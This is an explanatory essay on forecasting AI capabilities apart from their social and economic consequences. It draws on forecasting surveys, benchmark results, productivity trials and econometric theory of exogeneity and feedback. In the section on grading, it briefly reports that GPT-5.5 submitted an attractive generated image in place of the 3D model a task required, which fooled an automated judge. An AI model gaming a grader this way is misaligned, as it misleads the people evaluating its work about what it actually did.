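# Forecasting capabilities separately from their consequences

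## What does it mean to forecast capabilities apart from their consequences?

Technology forecasters try to estimate what future technologies will be able to do, when they will be able to do it, and what will follow. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) mostly begin by estimating when machines will be able to do some task. They leave for later, or for others, the questions of how many people will use the machines, how that will affect wages and how governments will respond. "The split" refers to this practice of forecasting capabilities first, without modelling their consequences.

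A forecast about capabilities can seem to contradict a forecast about their consequences when both may be right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The researcher is predicting when such a system will first appear, and the economist is predicting when the labour market will change, which could be fifteen years later.

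RAND's pair is invented, but it has a real counterpart. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of economists, AI experts, members of the public and forecasters with unusually accurate records, run between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey described three levels that AI might reach by 2030. At the "moderate" level, AI can complete almost any freelance coding job that takes an experienced person five days. At the "rapid" level, it surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks. The average economist put the chance of reaching one of these two levels at 61%. Yet the median economist expected fairly ordinary US economic growth of about 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in most official and private forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, which has the same title, lists the reasons the economists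 gave: slow and uneven diffusion, ageing populations, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres.

### Capability, adoption and feedback

A *capability* is something a technology can do when someone competent tries to make it work, whether or not anyone uses it that way. If engineers can get a car to drive itself across any city in the rain, the capability exists, even if the only such car never leaves their test track. A capability is *feasible* at a given price if it exists, or someone could build it, at that price, whatever people then choose to do. A driverless car might be feasible at a million dollars but not at fifty thousand.

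*Adoption* is the use of the technology by people and organisations, measured by how many use it and how much. *Diffusion* is the spread of adoption through a population over time. *Consequences* are all the capability's effects on society, including adoption, drivers' wages, crashes, licensing rules and protests. *Feedback* is the effect of those consequences on the capability's later growth. For example, fares pay for the next generation of cars, and recordings from the road help to train better software. A city that bans the fleet after a fatal crash cuts off both the fares and the recordings.

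*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) warns against confusing capability with productivity or welfare, since a system can beat people at selected tasks without bringing proportionate economic benefits. It is also a mistake to assume that people use a capability because they have access to it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, point to the "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after OpenAI released them, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. Use rose sharply when the company released GPT-5 with a switch that chose the model automatically, largely because users no longer had to pick one from a menu.

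### Three stages

Sarma and colleagues sort AI forecasts by their target, into three stages:

1. Capability existence: a system with the capability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that developed it.
2. Operational deployment: the capability is part of widely used products or workflows, but broad effects on society have not yet appeared.
3. Onset of societal transformation: AI begins to have measurable effects, on a significant scale, on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics.

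Computer scientists and AI researchers typically forecast whether a capability will exist, while economists forecast economic transformation. Sarma and colleagues don't name a profession that forecasts deployment, and they observe that most forecasting methods focus mainly on capability. So deployment, which has to connect the other two stages, gets the least attention.

That middle stage also includes several steps. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the same process into four: developers improve their methods, they turn the methods into products, individual users learn to work with the products, and organisations and laws change to fit. They write that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, which would seem to reach RAND's second stage, even though hardly anyone has changed how they work. Historians of electrification and other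 technologies have found lags of decades between deployment and diffusion, though software may move faster.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes external deployment, to customers or the public, from internal deployment, in which developers use a system themselves. A laboratory can use a new model in its own research before anyone outside knows that the model exists. The model's capabilities then have consequences without diffusing through the wider population.

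The stages describe one capability at a time, not AI as a whole. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argued that widespread societal transformation might come well before AI reaches human-level generality. If so, narrower systems will reach the third stage before AGI reaches the first, and AGI will appear in a society that earlier AI has already changed. A forecaster therefore cannot dismiss consequences because they follow capabilities, since the consequences of one system come before the capabilities of the next.

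### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

An *unconditional* forecast, such as "There is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow," is about what will happen, so it has to allow for every possible disruption and response. A *conditional* forecast applies only if a stated assumption holds, as in "If the front arrives by noon, there is an 80% chance of rain." If the front doesn't arrive by noon, the forecaster was neither right nor wrong.

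Central banks face this distinction when they forecast inflation, because inflation depends on interest rates, which the banks set. An inflation forecast therefore has to assume some path for the bank's own decisions, and the forecast is hard to use if nobody expects the bank to follow that path. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) advises a bank that cannot disclose the path it expects to use an unconditional forecast, in which the model generates the path, rather than rely on an assumption that may be inappropriate.

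The two kinds fit together by simple arithmetic. If S₁, S₂ and so on are scenarios that cannot overlap and leave nothing out, then the unconditional probability of an event A is

P(A) = P(A | S₁) × P(S₁) + P(A | S₂) × P(S₂) + …

where P(A | S₁) means the probability of A if S₁ comes true. Each scenario contributes its conditional forecast, weighted by how likely the scenario is.

Leaving out the weights can shift a date by years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives results from a panel that answered in April and May 2026. The median expert put at 80% the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050. A hasty reader will take 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. But half of 80% is 40%. To reach even odds overall one has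 to go further along the experts' conditional forecast, which reaches 75% in 2065, and a straight line between the two dates puts the answer in the late 2050s. (This is rough, since medians from separate questions need not combine so neatly.)

Consequences can affect the pace of AI progress even when a forecast leaves them out. A forecaster who extrapolates progress without modelling lawsuits, bans, booms or wars is in effect predicting when a capability will arrive on the condition that no such event changes the pace much. Some surveys of AI researchers include part of this condition as an instruction to assume that no major disruption interrupts science. When forecasters leave the condition unstated, readers will probably take the date as unconditional.

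A conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition is never met. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) describes how this can happen with warnings about risk. Forecasters announce that some risk is high, people act to reduce it, and the disaster does not happen. The forecasters could instead have estimated the probability of disaster if nobody took measures, but that estimate can't be scored once somebody takes them.

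### Three claims inside the split

People who defend or attack the split often treat it as one idea. It contains three claims, and the evidence for each is different.

The *conceptual claim* is that one can define and measure a capability apart from its use. A principle that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023 relies on this claim. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts, they held that a system's potential to substitute for human labour is enough for it to count as AGI. Actual deployment should not be a criterion, they argued, because legal, ethical and safety concerns can hold it back for reasons unrelated to the technology. Forecasters sometimes include market conditions, such as cost, in their definitions anyway. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI for its panel as a "commercially available" system with running costs of no more than five times the cost of equivalent human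 labour. Karger and colleagues told respondents that their scenarios described capabilities and not adoption, but they too counted a capability as achieved only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

The *causal claim* is that consequences do not feed back into capabilities enough to matter. If it holds, a modeller can treat capability as *exogenous*, meaning determined outside the process under study. How much feedback matters depends on how far ahead the forecast looks and how precise it needs to be. A feedback that shifts the pace of progress by a few per cent a year is negligible in a two-year forecast but may cause a large error in a twenty-year one. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) cautioned that AI progress and societal transformation could affect later progress "profoundly through complex mechanisms", so it asked experts about nearer and more limited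 scenarios.

The *practical claim* is that forecasting capabilities and consequences separately gives better or more useful forecasts. These are different standards, because a forecast can be accurate about a date that no decision depends on.

These claims can hold or fail separately. For driverless cars, the conceptual claim seems to hold, because engineers can count how often a safety driver has to take the wheel on a fixed test route without considering customers. The causal claim could still fail for the same cars, because fares and road data speed up development of the next version. The panel's definition of AGI illustrates the opposite case. If a government banned the sale of a finished system while research carried on exactly as before, the ban would not affect capabilities, so the causal claim would hold. But the conceptual claim would fail, because the panel's definition depends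 on the system being offered for sale, and the ban would therefore change the official date of AGI.

The practical claim is weaker still and can hold even if the causal claim is false. If nobody can estimate the feedback accurately, a five-year forecast that ignores it may be better than one that includes a bad guess. Narayanan and Kapoor keep the forecasts separate for a different reason, because they judge technical progress to be more predictable than social effects. If they are right, combining the two could make the forecast of technical progress less reliable.

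The practical claim can also fail when the other two hold. Suppose capabilities have a clean definition, their consequences don't feed back into them, and a labour ministry receives a perfect forecast of what AI will be able to do in 2030. The survey by Karger and colleagues suggests that the ministry would still lack most of what it needs. In the rapid scenario, the median economist forecast growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, one percentage point above the unconditional forecast. But the economists' 80% intervals, the ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value, ran from 1.0% to 7.0%. Certainty about capabilities would therefore shift the central forecast by much less than the uncertainty that remained. Karger and colleagues also found that most of the experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes came from different beliefs about how highly capable AI affects an economy,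 and less from different beliefs about the pace of AI.

That last result is harder to interpret because the scenarios fix capabilities in 2030, while the long-run outcomes are for 2050. Two economists can agree about capabilities in 2030 but forecast different growth rates because they disagree about how AI will develop over the following twenty years. Their disagreement would be counted as one about economic effects. The finding is therefore good evidence that a capability forecast for 2030 leaves much uncertainty about later outcomes, but weaker evidence that capabilities matter less than effects over the whole period.

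### Why it matters to someone who has to act

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect. Officials may impose ineffective or harmful rules if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence. In practice, how long they wait depends on which forecast they follow.

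Sarma and colleagues argue that different decisions call for different forecasts. In their view, forecasts of capability should guide safety and security measures, because a dangerous capability can do damage before many people have it. Forecasts of economic transformation can guide labour and education policy, where there is more time to observe and adjust. Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", so policymakers should concentrate on deployment and worry less about the speed of development.

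Which of them is right depends on how widely a model must be used to cause a given harm. Mass unemployment requires adoption by thousands of firms, and a government can watch that happen. A cyberattack on a power grid may need only one group with one copy of a model, so the harm could come very soon after the model exists. Narayanan and Kapoor's long causal chain fits mass unemployment much better than it fits the cyberattack.

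Officials also want to know what their own choices would change. Sarma and colleagues point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening is little help in judging whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance. They recommend framing forecasts as conditional questions, such as how the timeline would change under a different level of investment or a different diplomatic strategy. Sempere likewise thinks forecasts are more useful when someone commissions them for a specific decision, and finds that AI forecasts mostly have not been. But a forecaster who sets consequences aside can't tell a minister how a licensing law would change the arrival date of AGI, because regulation is one of those consequences.

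## Can a capability be defined and measured apart from its use?

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, is the best-known defence of the claim that a capability can be separated from its use. It compares nine definitions of AGI and draws six principles from them. The fourth, "Focus on Potential, not Deployment", excludes legal and social obstacles to a system's release from the definition of AGI.

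If one country banned a model and another allowed an identical copy, it would be strange to say that AGI existed only in the second. Morris and colleagues also lean towards including dangerous skills, such as deception and advanced biochemistry, in tests for AGI. Testers can look for those skills in a sealed environment, but the results couldn't establish that a model was AGI if the definition required its release.

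The same paper shows how hard it is to measure capability apart from use. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert", their level for systems that match at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults. They add that it may be only "Competent" (the 50th percentile) in practice, because most users can't write the prompts that produce its best pictures. They conclude that benchmarks should approximate performance in deployment, even though they want to define capability without reference to use.

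These aims are compatible if we specify whose use counts. If competent users set the standard, DALL-E 2 had an expert's capability by the paper's estimate, and the worse pictures ordinary users made are a matter of adoption. But testers must also be competent, and it is hard to know when they have tried well enough.

### What a test score depends on

People rarely use a model on its own. Developers wrap it in a *harness* (or scaffold), the software that gives it instructions, tools and access to files. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, because companies often don't disclose its parts and the parts may not be separable. They accept the awkward result that the intelligence testers attribute to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking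 up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events becomes a test of how well it searches.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) shows how much testers' choices can matter. Its 240 projects include architecture, animation and data analysis, and freelancers had already completed most of them for paying clients. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Fable 5 reached 16.1%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* has since revised that figure to 15.8%.

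The testers had also improved their methods. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review from the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026 agents had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose output costs more. Longer time limits and more software were not enough by themselves, since Claude Opus 4.5 had scored only about 4% after the testers first made those improvements. Still, the published results don't show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from better testing.

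A little notation makes the difficulty clearer. Let s(m, h, b) be the success rate of model m in harness h with budget b. The model's capability at that budget is the best result that any competent tester could get:

C(m, b) = the maximum of s(m, h, b) over all harnesses h

A test tries only one or a few harnesses, so it gives a lower bound on C. If the agent succeeds, the capability exists at that budget, but if it fails, a better harness might still have succeeded. Using a technology helps people find better harnesses. The Center for AI Safety now runs models in Claude Code and Codex CLI, products that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to working programmers, because such products have matured. C can still be defined apart from use, because the maximum doesn't depend on whether anyone has found it, but testers get closer to it when a technology has many users.

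Other errors push scores too high. Sarma and colleagues note in a RAND report that test questions leak into training data, and that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, with the best systems scoring too close to the top to be told apart. Graders can also be too generous. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom instead of rendering its own crude 3D model. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to catch this.

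### Prices

Many definitions, including the one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in surveys of AI researchers, require machines to do the work more cheaply than people. Some limit on cost is sensible, because without one a machine that cost a million dollars per invoice to run would count as able to do bookkeeping. But comparing the cost with wages makes the definition depend on the labour market.

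Mazeika and colleagues have a measure, "autoflation", that makes the dependence explicit. It is the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of a fixed bundle of projects when the client always picks the cheaper option:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(H, M) / Σ H

Here H is the professional's price for a project and M is the cost of the cheapest agent that completes it (infinite if none does). Take three projects priced at $100, $200 and $700. An agent completes the $100 project for $150 and the $200 project for $50, and fails the third. The client uses it only for the $200 project, so the total bill falls from $1,000 to $850, and autoflation is 15%. If professionals' prices halve, the agent reduces the bill from $500 to $450, and autoflation is 10%, although the agent is as good as before. The spread of AI could itself cause that fall in prices.

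The machine's cost also depends on adoption. Development costs are spread across customers, so a developer with a million of them can charge each one less than a developer with a hundred. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, cites an estimate by Svanberg and colleagues that only 23% of the tasks exposed to automation by computer vision would be cost-effective to automate. Cheaper systems would raise that share even if they could not recognise any new objects.

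Forecasters can avoid most of this problem by stating a dollar amount instead of comparing an agent's cost with wages. The claim "An agent can complete this project for $50 at 2026 prices" doesn't depend on what freelancers charge. It still depends on what the developer charges for computing, but it is much less sensitive to prices than the wage comparison is.

### Definitions by impact

Some forecasting targets include consequences in their definitions. *Transformative AI* usually means AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasting its arrival requires forecasting adoption, because even a very capable system would not qualify if it stayed in the laboratory and changed nothing.

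The "Modern Turing Test" proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, is a milder case. It gives an AI several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Morris and colleagues like its emphasis on complex, real tasks but find it narrow, and worry that it rewards the pursuit of profit alone. The result also depends on competitors, since the first system to find a profitable trade might pass while the thousandth copy fails with the same trade.

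OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues object that this implies deployment, because a system produces economic value only once it is in use. That reading seems too strict, since a system can outperform people in a test before anyone deploys it. A more serious problem is that the set of valuable work changes. If machines take over translation and its price collapses, employers no longer pay much for translation, and the valuable work that remains is disproportionately work that machines do badly. AI could therefore improve every year and still not outperform humans at most valuable work. This problem can be avoided by fixing the list of work at a particular date, as the Remote Labor Index does with its projects.

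Even specialists can confuse capability with use. Sarma and colleagues say the survey target "full automation of labor" requires economic deployment, but the survey defines it as the point at which machines *could* do every occupation.

### From tests to the field

If test scores measured useful capability well, people who received a high-scoring tool would work faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in early 2025 with a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task.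 When allowed AI, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers one of 38%.

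Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI and already knew their projects very well. The projects were large and complex. The AI was unreliable (programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions) and lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. The evidence on users' skill was unclear. Programmers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours. But the programmers had the models generate little text compared with intensive testing, so better technique might have got more out of the models.

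For early 2025, the trial is stronger evidence of poor measurement than of slow learning. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core code for tasks on some of these projects, but usually left out tests or documentation that the projects required. Such work would pass an automated check of the core code, but a maintainer would send it back. Thirty hours is also a short time to learn a new way of working, so slow learning may have contributed.

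More recent estimates no longer show the slowdown. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* noted in 2025 that the models had already become much more capable since the trial began. METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten programmers from the original trial took 18% less time when they could use AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

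METR considers these figures very weak evidence of the size of the speedup, because AI adoption had skewed which programmers and tasks were included. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. The missing people and tasks were probably those that AI helped most, so METR thinks the true speedup was larger. A blogger, TFD (2026), reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to save substantial time. But no reanalysis can recover the tasks that programmers never submitted. METR could assign fixed tasks instead,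 though this would make the experiment less realistic.

Without a good comparison group, researchers have turned to weaker evidence. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. Part of the difference may come from tasks that are quick with AI but hardly matter, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small dataset. Researchers at Epoch AI similarly warn that estimates of the time software engineers save with OpenAI's Codex are an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, is more confident. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa infers that coding agents had more than doubled the output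 of Anthropic's researchers. This inference assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

Individual gains can also fail to benefit the team. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 the individual gains had persisted, but time spent on review, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster. The extra review time seems to reflect slow learning by organisations that haven't yet changed how they check code. The bugs suggest that some of the measured output was never worth much. Both explanations of the gap probably apply here, but the data don't show how much of it each accounts for.

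When agents work alone in a test, the user's learning can't affect the results, but scores still differ widely between tests. According to Brand and Burnham, the top score in February 2026 was 74% on GDPval, OpenAI's test of mostly research and writing tasks from 44 occupations, and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. The difference comes from the choice of tasks and from how well each harness suited them.

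### Where separate measurement works

A capability can be measured without customers if the task is narrow, the budget is fixed and the standard is clear. One project in the Remote Labor Index is to redesign an engagement ring around a marquise-cut stone and deliver a 3D model with realistic images. Fable 5 had a day and $150, and its ring was much better than earlier attempts but still not professional, because it had skimped on the prongs that hold the stone. Evaluators judge whether a "reasonable client" would accept the work, and they agree with one another more than 94% of the time. That standard comes from the marketplace, but the testers set it in advance, and it doesn't change with the number of people who buy AI-designed rings.

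Broad economic capability is harder to define and measure, partly because no single scale describes it. Forecasters often summarise AI progress by how long people take to do the tasks that AI can complete. But Center for AI Safety researchers found that agents did no worse on the index's projects that had taken people longer, so task length is not a useful measure there. The index also covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of freelance work, and its designers left out projects that require physical labour, conversation with people or a long wait for results. Brand and Burnham therefore argue that even a very high score would not mean that AI could take over whole jobs. Workers also have to find out what a client wants and fit the work to a company's policies. Testers can simulate some of this, but they need to observe real clients and companies to check the simulation.

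Fixing the list of tasks keeps a broad measure independent of use, but the list goes out of date. Erdil reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could do, which omitted programming, mathematics, image generation and answering questions. Forecasters who tracked only the tasks in that table would have missed most of what people used AI for nine years later.

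## When can one process be forecast without the other?

If the causal claim is true, a forecaster with a good measure of capability can extrapolate it without looking at anything else. Economists have studied the same problem since at least the 1960s, because they often forecast one series, such as spending, while taking another, such as interest rates, as given. Their conditions also apply to capability in year t, written C(t), and society's response in the same year, written S(t). S combines adoption, investment, regulation and everything else into one number, which is crude but enough to show how the conditions work.

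### Does the past of S help to predict C?

Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, defined causality by prediction. One series causes another if its past makes predictions of the other more accurate, even for someone who already has all other information. Granger measured accuracy by the variance of the prediction errors. Chamberlain (1982), in *The General Equivalence of Granger and Sims Causality*, extended the definition to whole probability distributions, so that it also suits data such as passes and fails. In that form, the causal claim is

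P(C(t) | past C, past S) = P(C(t) | past C)

where "past C" means all values of C before year t. Someone who knows the full history of capability learns nothing more about its future from the history of society's response. Economists then say that S does not *Granger-cause* C.

Tests of this condition can indicate an influence that doesn't exist. Suppose cheaper chips raise adoption this year and capability next year. Past adoption will help predict capability, even though adoption doesn't affect capability. Granger's definition avoids this problem only by assuming that the forecaster has all the information in the universe. Real tests use only a few data series, and Hendry (2017), in *Granger Causality*, warns that their results can't establish causality in either direction.

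The tests can also miss an influence. Hendry points out that changes in one process may alter the parameters of another, such as its average rate of growth. If small swings in public opinion had no visible effect on a technology for twenty years, and a ban then halved its rate of progress, a test on those twenty years would show that S does not Granger-cause C.

The direction of influence between two processes can change. In Hendry's example, movements of money determined interest rates in the participating countries under the gold standard, but when currencies float, interest rates can affect the flow of money. A relationship estimated under one exchange-rate system may therefore be wrong under the other.

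### Weak, strong and super exogeneity

Forecasters who adopt the split divide one problem into two. The rules of probability allow them to write

P(C(t), S(t) | past) = P(C(t) | past) × P(S(t) | C(t), past)

where "past" covers both series. P(C(t) | past) is the capability forecast, and P(S(t) | C(t), past) is the forecast of consequences for a given capability. The equation is always true. What needs justifying is working on one part without the other, and that depends on what the forecaster wants to do. Engle, Hendry and Richard (1983), in *Exogeneity*, distinguished three conditions, which Hendry restates.

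If C is *weakly exogenous*, a researcher can use past data to estimate how S responds to C without modelling C. Weak exogeneity requires that what the researcher wants to know depend only on the parameters of the response, and that those parameters have no link with the parameters of the capability process. Learning how fast capability grows would then give no information about how society responds to a given level of it.

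Expectations can break this condition. Suppose firms adopt a technology according to what they expect it to do next year, so that S(t) is half of expected capability. If capability grows by g a year on average, then

S(t) = 0.5 × (C(t) + g) = 0.5·C(t) + 0.5·g

The growth rate g is a parameter of the capability process, but it also appears in the response. Economists with data from a period when g was 1 would find that S = 0.5·C + 0.5. If g rises to 3, the correct equation is S = 0.5·C + 1.5, and the old one underestimates adoption at every level of capability.

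*Strong exogeneity* is weak exogeneity plus the condition that S does not Granger-cause C. Forecasters need it when they assume a path for capability and predict society's response along that path for more than one year. If the response changes capability, the assumed path can't hold, and the forecast of the response will be biased. One-year forecasts avoid this problem because they start from the latest known value of C.

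*Super exogeneity* is weak exogeneity plus the condition that the parameters of the response stay the same when the process behind C changes. Policy analysis requires it because a policy deliberately changes one of the processes. If the analysis covers several years, the policy must also stay on its assumed path, so the outcome must not Granger-cause the policy. If a minister asks how a licensing law would change the arrival date of AGI, the roles of C and S are reversed. The law is part of S, so S must be super exogenous for the growth of capability.

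*An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity* (Hendry and Santos, 2010) defines super exogeneity for a stated class of interventions, because no relationship can hold under every change. For example, an equation for adoption might still hold if research sped up, but not if a war broke out.

Pearl (2010), in *Exogeneity Revisited*, objects that the 1983 definitions depend on notation. Take two yes-or-no variables, X and Y. If a researcher describes them by the probabilities of their four combinations, the same parameters appear in the distribution of X and in the distribution of Y given X, so X would never count as exogenous. If the researcher uses the probability of X and the probabilities of Y given each value of X, no parameter appears in both, and X would always count as exogenous. Pearl replaces super exogeneity with a condition that doesn't mention parameters. For capability and its consequences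 it reads

P(S | do(C = c)) = P(S | C = c)

where do(C = c) means that somebody sets capability to c, instead of merely observing it there. An investment boom that raises both capability and adoption violates this condition. A laboratory that reached the same capability without a boom would see less adoption than past data suggest. Pearl's version is easier to apply to a single intervention, because the forecaster only has to ask what else was happening when capability was at c.

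### Weak links

The causal claim is exactly true of few technologies, since sales usually pay for some of the research, but it could still be close enough to true. In *Aggregation of variables in dynamic systems*, Simon and Ando (1961) studied *nearly decomposable* systems, whose parts are only weakly linked.

Two flats separated by a thick wall are an example. If someone opens a window in one flat, the temperature soon evens out across its rooms, while the neighbours notice nothing. A forecaster can treat the flats separately for the first hour or two. Over several days, heat leaks through the wall and the flats affect each other. By then the differences between rooms have gone, so the forecaster needs only one average temperature for each flat.

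Simon and Ando showed that one can represent any such system as a set of independent parts in the short run and as a summary system with one variable for each part in the long run. This justifies ignoring weak links when studying one part over a short period. In *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, Courtois (1975) later worked out how accurate the approximation is for systems with random changes. The error depends on the strongest link between the parts and on how each part is connected internally.

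Capability can be forecast before its consequences under a weaker condition than near-decomposability. Society may respond strongly to capability, as long as that response has little effect on later capability.

### A two-equation example

Suppose that capability and society's response both start at 0 and then follow

C(t+1) = C(t) + 1 + 0.1·S(t)

S(t+1) = S(t) + 0.3·(C(t) − S(t))

Capability grows by 1 unit a year on its own, and each unit of the response, S, adds another 0.1 a year. The response closes 30% of the gap between it and capability each year. A forecaster who ignores S predicts growth of 1 unit a year. The table compares that forecast with the true values and with the values under negative feedback (−0.1 instead of +0.1).

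| Year | Forecast ignoring S | C with positive feedback | C with negative feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3.03 | 2.97 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.39 | 7.89 |
| 20 | 20 | 37.95 | 9.97 |

With positive feedback, the forecast is 1% too low at year 3, 5% too low at year 5 and 19% too low at year 10. By year 20 capability is almost twice the forecast. The feedback has the same strength throughout, but its effects take time to build up. S is still 0 in year 1 and reaches only 0.3 in year 2, so C first departs from the forecast in year 3. In the long run both series grow by about 7.9% a year, so capability curves upward while the forecast remains a straight line.

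With negative feedback, capability grows more slowly and levels off at about 10, where a response of 10 subtracts 1 unit a year and cancels all the growth capability would otherwise have had. S might represent rules that tighten as a technology becomes more powerful.

The true values with positive and negative feedback are both within about 6% of the same forecast after five years, but one is nearly four times the other after twenty years. Five years of accurate forecasts are therefore weak evidence that feedback will stay unimportant.

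The error also affects the forecast of consequences. If the forecaster puts the predicted capabilities (0, 1, 2 and so on) into the second equation, the predicted response at year 10 is 6.76, but the actual response with positive feedback is 7.73. The equation for society's response is correct, but the capability path put into it is wrong because strong exogeneity fails.

### Why a trend line does not ignore society

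The forecaster in the table knew that capability would grow by exactly 1 a year without society's help. Nobody knows that rate for a real technology, so forecasters fit a trend to past capability, which already includes the effects of sales, investment and regulation.

In the example with positive feedback, the trend can contain all of the feedback. By the first equation, 0.1·S(t) must equal C(t+1) − C(t) − 1. Substituting this into the equation for the following year, and using the second equation for S(t+1), gives

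C(t+2) = 1.7·C(t+1) − 0.67·C(t) + 0.3

The new rule doesn't include S. It gives 1.7 × 2 − 0.67 × 1 + 0.3 = 3.03 for year 3 and, applied repeatedly, 12.39 for year 10. Two past values of capability are enough to predict every later one, because the forecaster can work out society's response from them.

S therefore does not Granger-cause C by the definition above, even though C depends on S in the first equation. Granger warned that the theory doesn't apply to series without any randomness. If we add some, past values of S help forecast C. Suppose an unexpected grant raises S by 2 in year 6. Capability in year 7 will be 0.2 higher than the rule predicts, and only someone who watches S can forecast this. A year later the rule is accurate again, because capability in year 7 already reflects the grant.

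A straight trend line is less accurate but still reflects some of the feedback. Between years 5 and 10, capability with positive feedback rises by about 1.43 a year. Extending the line at that slope gives 19.5 at year 15, when the true value is 22.8. Starting from the right value in year 10 but adding only 1 a year gives 17.4. The trend line includes the average effect of feedback between years 5 and 10 but misses the acceleration.

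Both the rule and the line depend on society continuing to respond as it did before. Suppose the feedback changes from +0.1 to −0.1 in year 10, perhaps because governments that had subsidised the technology begin to restrict it. Capability then hardly changes, and is 12.4 in year 15. The rule, which made no errors in the first ten years, predicts 22.8.

### The Lucas critique

Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, criticised the way economists used the large economic models of the time to forecast the effects of policy. They estimated a model's parameters from past data, then changed a tax or an interest rate in the model. But the parameters summarise decisions by consumers and firms, which depend on the policies they expect. In Lucas's notation, the parameters θ are a function θ(λ) of the rule λ that the government follows, so economists can use data collected under one rule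 to estimate θ only for that rule.

Lucas's best-known example concerns inflation. Sellers see the price in their own market but can't tell at once whether a rise is local or general, so they produce more when prices rise faster than they expected. Suppose inflation averages 2% and everyone expects 2%. Output will be unusually high in years when inflation is 4%, and an economist will find what looks like a stable trade-off between inflation and output. If the government then aims for 4% every year, sellers come to expect 4% and the extra output disappears.

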